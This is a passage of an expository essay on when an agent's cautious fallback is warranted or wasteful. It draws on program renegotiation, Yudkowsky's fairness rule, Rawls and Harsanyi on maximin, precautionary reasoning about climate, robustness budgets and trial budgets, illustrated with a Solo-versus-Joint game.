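3. Name a set of outcomes that are at least as good for both sides and that this program would accept instead. The set can depend on the other program's code.
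4. If the two sets overlap, play an efficient outcome from the overlap. If not, play the defaults.

Under certain beliefs, each side can expect at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. For the assistants, that payoff is 1 each instead of 0. The first assistant can offer to accept every outcome that is worth exactly 1 to the second user and at least 1 to its own user. These outcomes give the second user no more than slot 1 would, so the offer doesn't weaken the first assistant's case for slot 1. If the second assistant makes the matching offer, both offers include the outcome where each user gets 1.

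The agents must be certain that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate, and that adding these outcomes to their set won't lead the other side to withdraw outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an agent accepts a larger set when it expects to lose nothing by doing so.

No stronger guarantee is possible under these assumptions. When both assistants are getting 1, either could still get 3. If each is confident that the other will eventually concede almost everything, both will offer only tiny concessions. Even after many rounds of renegotiation, they may finish barely above 1, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each an average of 2.

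The value of the assurance therefore depends on the game. In the stag hunt, the only efficient outcome is Joint with Joint, so renegotiation assures both agents of 10 a day. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome where one agent plays Joint and earns 0 while its partner plays Solo is also efficient. The lowest efficient payoff is below the 4 each agent gets by default, so the result does not raise the floor.

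### Partners with another idea of fairness

Agents that want to cooperate can still disagree about how to share the gains. An agent that accepts any deal above its minimum payoff encourages partners to demand nearly everything, but one that insists on its own idea of a fair split may get no deal. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests accepting an unfair deal only if the partner also gets less than it would under the split the agent considers fair.

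Suppose the agent in the prisoner's dilemma thinks both players should play Joint every day, for a payoff of 10 each. Its partner thinks it deserves to play Solo one day in eight while the agent plays Joint. The table shows average daily payoffs.

| Eight-day schedule | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's idea of fairness: both play Joint every day | 10 | 10 |
| Partner's idea: seven days of mutual Joint, one day when only the agent plays Joint | 8.75 | 10.25 |
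| Possible compromise: six days of mutual Joint, one day when only the agent plays Joint, one day when both play Solo | 8 | 9.5 |
| No deal: both play Solo every day | 4 | 4 |

The agent should refuse the partner's schedule, because the partner would gain by demanding it. The agent can accept the compromise, because the partner gets 9.5 instead of 10 and has no reason to exaggerate its claim. The partner can accept the compromise by the same rule, because the agent gets 8 instead of the 8.75 that the partner considers fair. Both do much better than they would with no deal.

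An agent can prepare a series of such offers, each worse for both sides. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the first offer gives each side 100, the second gives the agent 98 and the partner 99, and the third gives them 96 and 98. If the offers become too lopsided, the agent stops and falls back to the no-deal outcome.

The compromise wastes some of the gains by design. A commenter on the post proposed giving each side what the other considers its fair share, here 8.75 for the agent and 10 for the partner, which would leave both better off than under the compromise. But the partner would then get 10 however little it thought the agent deserved. Another commenter objected that a careless or spiteful partner could therefore hurt the agent with an extreme claim without losing anything itself. With even a small penalty for unfair claims, the partner would lose something too.

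Yudkowsky's rule takes a fair division as given, but game theory has no standard way to compare one agent's payoffs with another's. The agent must also take the partner's other opportunities into account. If the partner can make up its loss by striking the same deal with someone else, it loses nothing by making an unfair demand, and the agent rewards that demand by accepting it.

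## How to tell warranted caution from needless caution

Anyone who knows an agent's true environment can easily work out how much the agent lost by being cautious, but a designer has to judge beforehand whether keeping to the fallback is prudent or wasteful. Philosophers have debated much the same question since 1971, when John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice*.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

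Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. He argued that they would choose by maximin, and so would prefer rules that protect their liberties and a minimum income to rules that maximise total or average welfare. He did not recommend maximin in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it rational only under three conditions:

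- The chooser has no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the maximin option guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

An agent that knows nothing about its partner has no probabilities to use, but Rawls's conditions still don't support playing Solo forever, because 10 a day is much better than 4 and most agents can tolerate a day that pays nothing. The conditions would support it if Joint paid only 5 and a no-show meant losing 1,000.

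Rawls later wrote that the lack of probabilities mattered least of the three. This fits a distinction in Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) between planning for the worst because you can't assign probabilities and giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when you can. Buchak thinks the second is the better foundation for worst-case reasoning. On that view, an agent could be right to stay cautious after it has learned the odds.

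In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) uses Rawls's conditions to defend the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious threats before science has fully established them. He answers critics who call the principle extreme and irrational by applying it only where all three conditions hold. He argues that climate change qualifies because some predicted outcomes are catastrophic, nobody knows the probability of abrupt change, and stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's estimate that, at this cost, Americans' income per head would double in 2062 instead of 2060.

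Gardiner developed the argument in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), adding that a threat must be realistic to count. This condition excludes far-fetched disasters, but it also reintroduces judgments of probability. As Sunstein notes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already given it a low probability.

### Harsanyi's objection

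The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was a bad rule for almost any decision. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) describes someone in New York who can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi objects that maximin lets a bad outcome determine the choice no matter how unlikely that outcome is.

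He accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where maximising expected utility would give nearly the same results. The daily choice fits this claim when Rawls's conditions hold. If Joint pays 5 and a no-show costs 1,000, Joint has the higher expected payoff only when p is above 99.9%, so someone maximising expected payoff will nearly always choose Solo, which is also the maximin choice. If Joint pays 10,000 instead, the threshold falls to about 9%. The two rules can then give very different results, but Rawls's condition about small gains no longer holds.

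One reply to Harsanyi is that airlines' crash rates are known, so his example isn't a case of Knightian uncertainty. Maxmin expected utility would average over a known crash risk and could well recommend the flight. Sunstein similarly argues that the common objection that maximin presupposes infinite risk aversion makes sense only if the chooser has probabilities to ignore. He concedes that the objection has force when the chance of disaster is known to lie in a narrow range of small values, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

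Defenders of Rawls also stress that the choice he describes is made once and can't be undone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that maximin is usually irrational for people who can recover their losses and choose again. An agent that chooses between Solo and Joint every day is normally in that position.

Harsanyi's complaint still applies to anyone who builds an uncertainty set. If the set includes a partner who never comes, Joint's worst case is 0, even if the designer thinks the chance of meeting such a partner is one in a million. The complaint also applies to the unweighted mixtures that Aryal and colleagues used.

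Harsanyi's solution is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. If every p is equally likely, Joint averages 5 and beats Solo. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the answer does depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the partner is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to come, Joint averages 5. Adding a third equally likely possibility, that he doesn't know about the project, lowers the average to 3.3, and the agent should then play Solo.

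Some of Harsanyi's other examples concern the distribution of goods, such as whether a doctor should give scarce medicine to the worse-off of two patients. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choices under uncertainty "two very different things", and only the rule for choices under uncertainty is relevant to an agent's fallback.

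Sunstein takes a position between the two camps. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much one gives up to avoid it. A decision-maker can often answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose one option yields between −5 and 10 and another between −6 and 15. Someone following maximin picks the first, which is sensible if the step from −5 to −6 means death, but not if it means a minor inconvenience.

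He also points out that a society that pays to eliminate one potential catastrophe of unknown probability may have no money left for severe hazards that have a 90% chance of occurring. He therefore disputes Gardiner's claim that climate precautions cost little, noting that very rapid cuts in emissions could raise energy prices and increase poverty. Both agree that maximin suits cases where little is lost by following it, but they disagree about how much would be lost in the case of climate change.

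### Checking for a better policy with the same floor

An agent's caution is needless, whatever one's attitude to risk, if another policy is never worse and sometimes better. Abate and colleagues define best-effort policies as those that no other policy dominates in this way.

Regulators use a simple form of the same check when they compare a known cost with a range of benefits. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. The benefits exceed the cost by at least $50 million, so regulators can judge the rule worthwhile without knowing how likely each figure in the range is.

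A policy can keep the same floor and do better in some cases, yet still fail the check. Suppose Solo always yields at least 4 but occasionally yields 8. After a day with 8, the agent can play Joint once and still be sure of 400 over 100 days, because the extra 4 covers the possible loss. But if the partner stays away, the agent ends up with 4 less than if it had played Solo every day. Neither policy dominates the other, so the choice depends on how much the agent values money above the floor, which is Rawls's second condition again.

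The dominance check also misses some caution that loses a lot. If the agent thinks its partner might never come, no policy dominates playing Solo every day, because any policy that tries Joint earns less with such a partner. An agent can therefore pass the check and still lose 5 a day forever.

### Checking whether the uncertainty set is too wide

A designer can detect an overly wide set by comparing its predictions with what happens. Suppose a planner uses early records to calculate a 95% lower bound on each of 60 partners' attendance rates, and longer records later show the actual rates. If the bounds are exact, about three partners should fall below their bounds. The chance that none do is only 4.6%, so that result would suggest the bounds are too loose. If ten do, the set is too narrow and the floor can't be trusted.

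The same comparison works for a single partner if the agent can watch him on Solo days. After three successes in three trials, the planner allows for a p as low as 0.29. Suppose the partner then comes on 18 of the next 20 days. A p of 0.29 would produce a record that good only about once in 50 million tries, so the designer can safely drop that value. But if the planner's set of possibilities lets p change from day to day, no record can rule out a low p tomorrow.

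Even when each bound is reasonable, a planner may be too cautious about all of them failing together. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim dealt with this in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), a standard work on optimisation with uncertain data. They let the designer choose a number Γ and protect against any Γ of the n uncertain quantities taking their worst values at once. The price of robustness is the performance lost as Γ rises. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that the result is worse than the planner's figure is at most

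exp( −Γ² / (2n) )

Suppose the agent has 20 tasks a day, each with a different partner. It estimates that each partner shows up 65% of the time, but each partner's true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Working solo on every task yields 80 a day. Working jointly on every task yields 130 a day on average if the estimates are right, and each partner whose true rate is 30% lowers that average by 3.5.

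| Γ | Joint's average with Γ partners at their worst | Limit on the chance of a lower average | Planner's choice | Average pay if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 102 | 20% | Joint | 130 |
| 11 | 91.5 | 4.9% | Joint | 130 |
| 14 | 81 | 0.7% | Joint | 130 |
| 15 | 77.5 | 0.4% | Solo | 80 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.005% | Solo | 80 |

A designer can plot the floor and the average pay for sets of different sizes and look for the point where more protection sharply lowers average pay. Here that point lies between Γ = 14 and Γ = 15, where the planner gives up 50 a day. By the formula, the chance that Joint is worse than Solo is at most 0.6%, and the shortfall is at most 20 a day. Protection against all 20 partners at once looks needless unless losing that 20 a day would be ruinous.

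This conclusion holds only if the errors are independent. If a rail strike could keep all the partners at home, they might well reach their worst rates together, and Γ = 20 would be the right setting. The formula is also of little use when only a few quantities matter. With four partners, it gives an upper limit of 14% even at Γ = 4, when the true chance is zero.

### A budget for trials

The third kind of needless caution is leaving a question open when a small, reversible trial could settle it. Suppose the agent has 100 days and learns about its partner only when it plays Joint. Playing Solo every day guarantees 400. Each no-show earns 4 less than Solo, so six trials of Joint risk at most 24, or 6% of the guaranteed amount. If the partner comes nine days in ten, Joint earns 5 more a day than Solo on average, or 470 more over the remaining 94 days.

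The agent is safer if it limits its losses throughout, as M-Qubed does with its tolerance. It keeps a running balance of what it has earned minus what Solo would have earned. It plays Joint as long as one more no-show would leave the balance at −24 or higher, and otherwise plays Solo for the remaining days. A fixed trial followed by a permanent decision would not protect the agent well enough. Suppose it commits to Joint if the partner comes on at least three of the first six days. A partner who comes only one day in five has a 10% chance of passing this trial, and the agent would then lose an average of 188 over the other 94 days.

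The agent is then guaranteed at least 376, whatever its partner does. With a partner who comes nine days in ten, it gives up on Joint in fewer than one in 250,000 runs and earns almost 900 on average. Choosing Joint on 60% of days, the mixture that minimises the largest regret, guarantees only 160.

The rule protects the original floor but not later gains. If the partner comes on the first 50 days and never again, the agent will be 300 ahead after day 50, then lose 200 of that by continuing to play Joint for the other 50 days. A designer can prevent this by measuring losses from the highest balance reached so far.

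Whether a trial is worthwhile also depends on how long the agent can use the result. Suppose the partner either comes nine days in ten or never comes. Over 100 days, the agent gains about 500 if the partner is good and loses 24 if not, so the trial is worthwhile on average if the chance of a good partner is above 5%. With ten days left, the possible gain falls to 50, so the chance must be above 32%.

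The budget requires the designer to accept a slightly lower floor. Many people seem willing to accept that kind of tradeoff. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which people chose principles for distributing income. Most preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum to either maximin or the highest average alone. But an agent that needs the full 400, for instance to repay a loan, can't afford even one failed trial.

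Waiting for more information can replace a trial only if information arrives in the meantime. In guidance that was in force until 2023, the US government told regulators to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has drawbacks too. An agent that learns nothing on Solo days has the drawbacks of delay without the benefit of new information.

### A partner who waits for higher stakes

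Good behaviour in small matters may be weak evidence of good behaviour in large ones. Suppose the partner comes on each of the first 50 days and then proposes a bigger project, in which the agent gains 100 if he comes and loses 300 if he doesn't. The exact 95% lower bound on the probability that he comes is 0.94, which gives the project an expected gain of over 75. If his record carries over to the project, refusing looks needlessly cautious.

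However, a partner waiting for a chance to profit from a betrayal would have built up the same record, so the data can't distinguish him from an honest partner. Similarly, no past observation could count against Cohen and Hutter's models that change only after an unprecedented event. The dominance check doesn't help either, because accepting is better if the partner is honest and refusing is better if he isn't.

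The trial budget does give an answer, because it depends on the size of the possible loss, not on a forecast. The agent is 300 ahead of Solo and would lose 304 in a betrayal. Its balance would then be −4, which is within the limit of 24, so it can accept. If it stood to lose 400 instead, its balance would fall to −104, so it should refuse. The agent can let the stakes rise only as fast as its past gains allow. A designer who measures losses from the highest balance would refuse both offers, since either could erase all the agent's gains.

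Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic helps here if the designer looks beyond the record to the partner's incentives. A partner who would gain nothing from betrayal is a less credible threat than one who would collect the 300.

### A trial that cannot be undone

Suppose again that the first no-show on a Joint day bankrupts the agent. A failed trial on the first of the 100 days then costs 400 instead of 4. The possible loss shrinks each day, but it doesn't fall to the budget of 24 until day 95, when a trial's result is almost worthless. The budget therefore rules out every trial that could have been useful. This is close to the irrevocable choice that Rawls had in mind, and caution is warranted if the agent can accept 4 a day but not bankruptcy.

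The case is harder if inaction is irreversible too. If the partner will leave for good unless the agent joins him on the first day, playing Solo also rules out a valuable future. The agent then has no reversible option to test and can't wait for a longer record.

On climate policy, the philosopher Henry Shue argues that a gamble on weak emissions cuts might be the last one possible. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) agree that the danger is urgent but object that nobody knows in enough detail how to run a world energy system without carbon emissions, and that some measures may carry catastrophic risks of their own. Maximin can still rank two options that both risk catastrophe by their worst outcomes. But Rawls's argument for using it requires at least one option whose worst outcome is acceptable, and climate policy may offer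 none.

### When other people bear the harm

The budget of 24 counts only the agent's own losses. Suppose each no-show also costs the neighbours 20, perhaps because an abandoned project blocks their road. Six failed trials would then cost the agent 24 and the neighbours 120. If the agent has to compensate the neighbours, a single no-show uses up the whole budget, and Joint beats Solo only when p is above 0.8. With a partner who comes nine days in ten, Joint is still worth 3 more a day than Solo.

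Without compensation, the numbers aren't enough to decide whether the agent may run the trial at all. Steigleder and colleagues make a similar criticism of attempts to apply Rawls's argument to real decisions. The choosers in Rawls's thought experiment protect themselves, whereas in climate policy the people who pay for precautions are mostly not the people whom the precautions protect. Ethical theories offer no ready-made answer, because rights-based ones tend to forbid imposing any risk on others and utilitarian ones need reliable probabilities.

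Caution can also harm other people, as when a stopped robotaxi blocks a road. If the neighbours lost 5 for each day of Solo, for instance because they were waiting for the shared project to finish, the comparison should include that loss too. All three checks can include such effects, but only after someone decides how much each person's loss should count.

### Two agents that wait for each other

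Suppose the partner is a second agent, as in the stag hunt, and each sees afterwards what the other did. Both play Solo until the other shows willingness to cooperate. A designer who compared their pessimistic forecasts with the outcomes would find them accurate and conclude that the caution was warranted. The caution would also pass the dominance check.

Only a trial can reveal that the partner was willing all along. If both agents begin their trials on the first day, they earn 10 each from the start. If each instead spreads its six trials at random over the 100 days, they have a 68% chance of never playing Joint on the same day. Making the trials early and in a row is therefore better, and it also gives a partner who responds a day late something to respond to.

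An agent loses less by going first than it seems. Suppose the partner will play Joint from the day after it sees the agent do so. If the agent begins today, it earns 0 today and 10 tomorrow. If it waits and the partner happens to begin tomorrow, it earns 4 on each of the two days. Either way it earns 10 a day from the third day, so it earns 2 more in total by starting today. If the partner never responds, the agent stops after six days and has lost 24.
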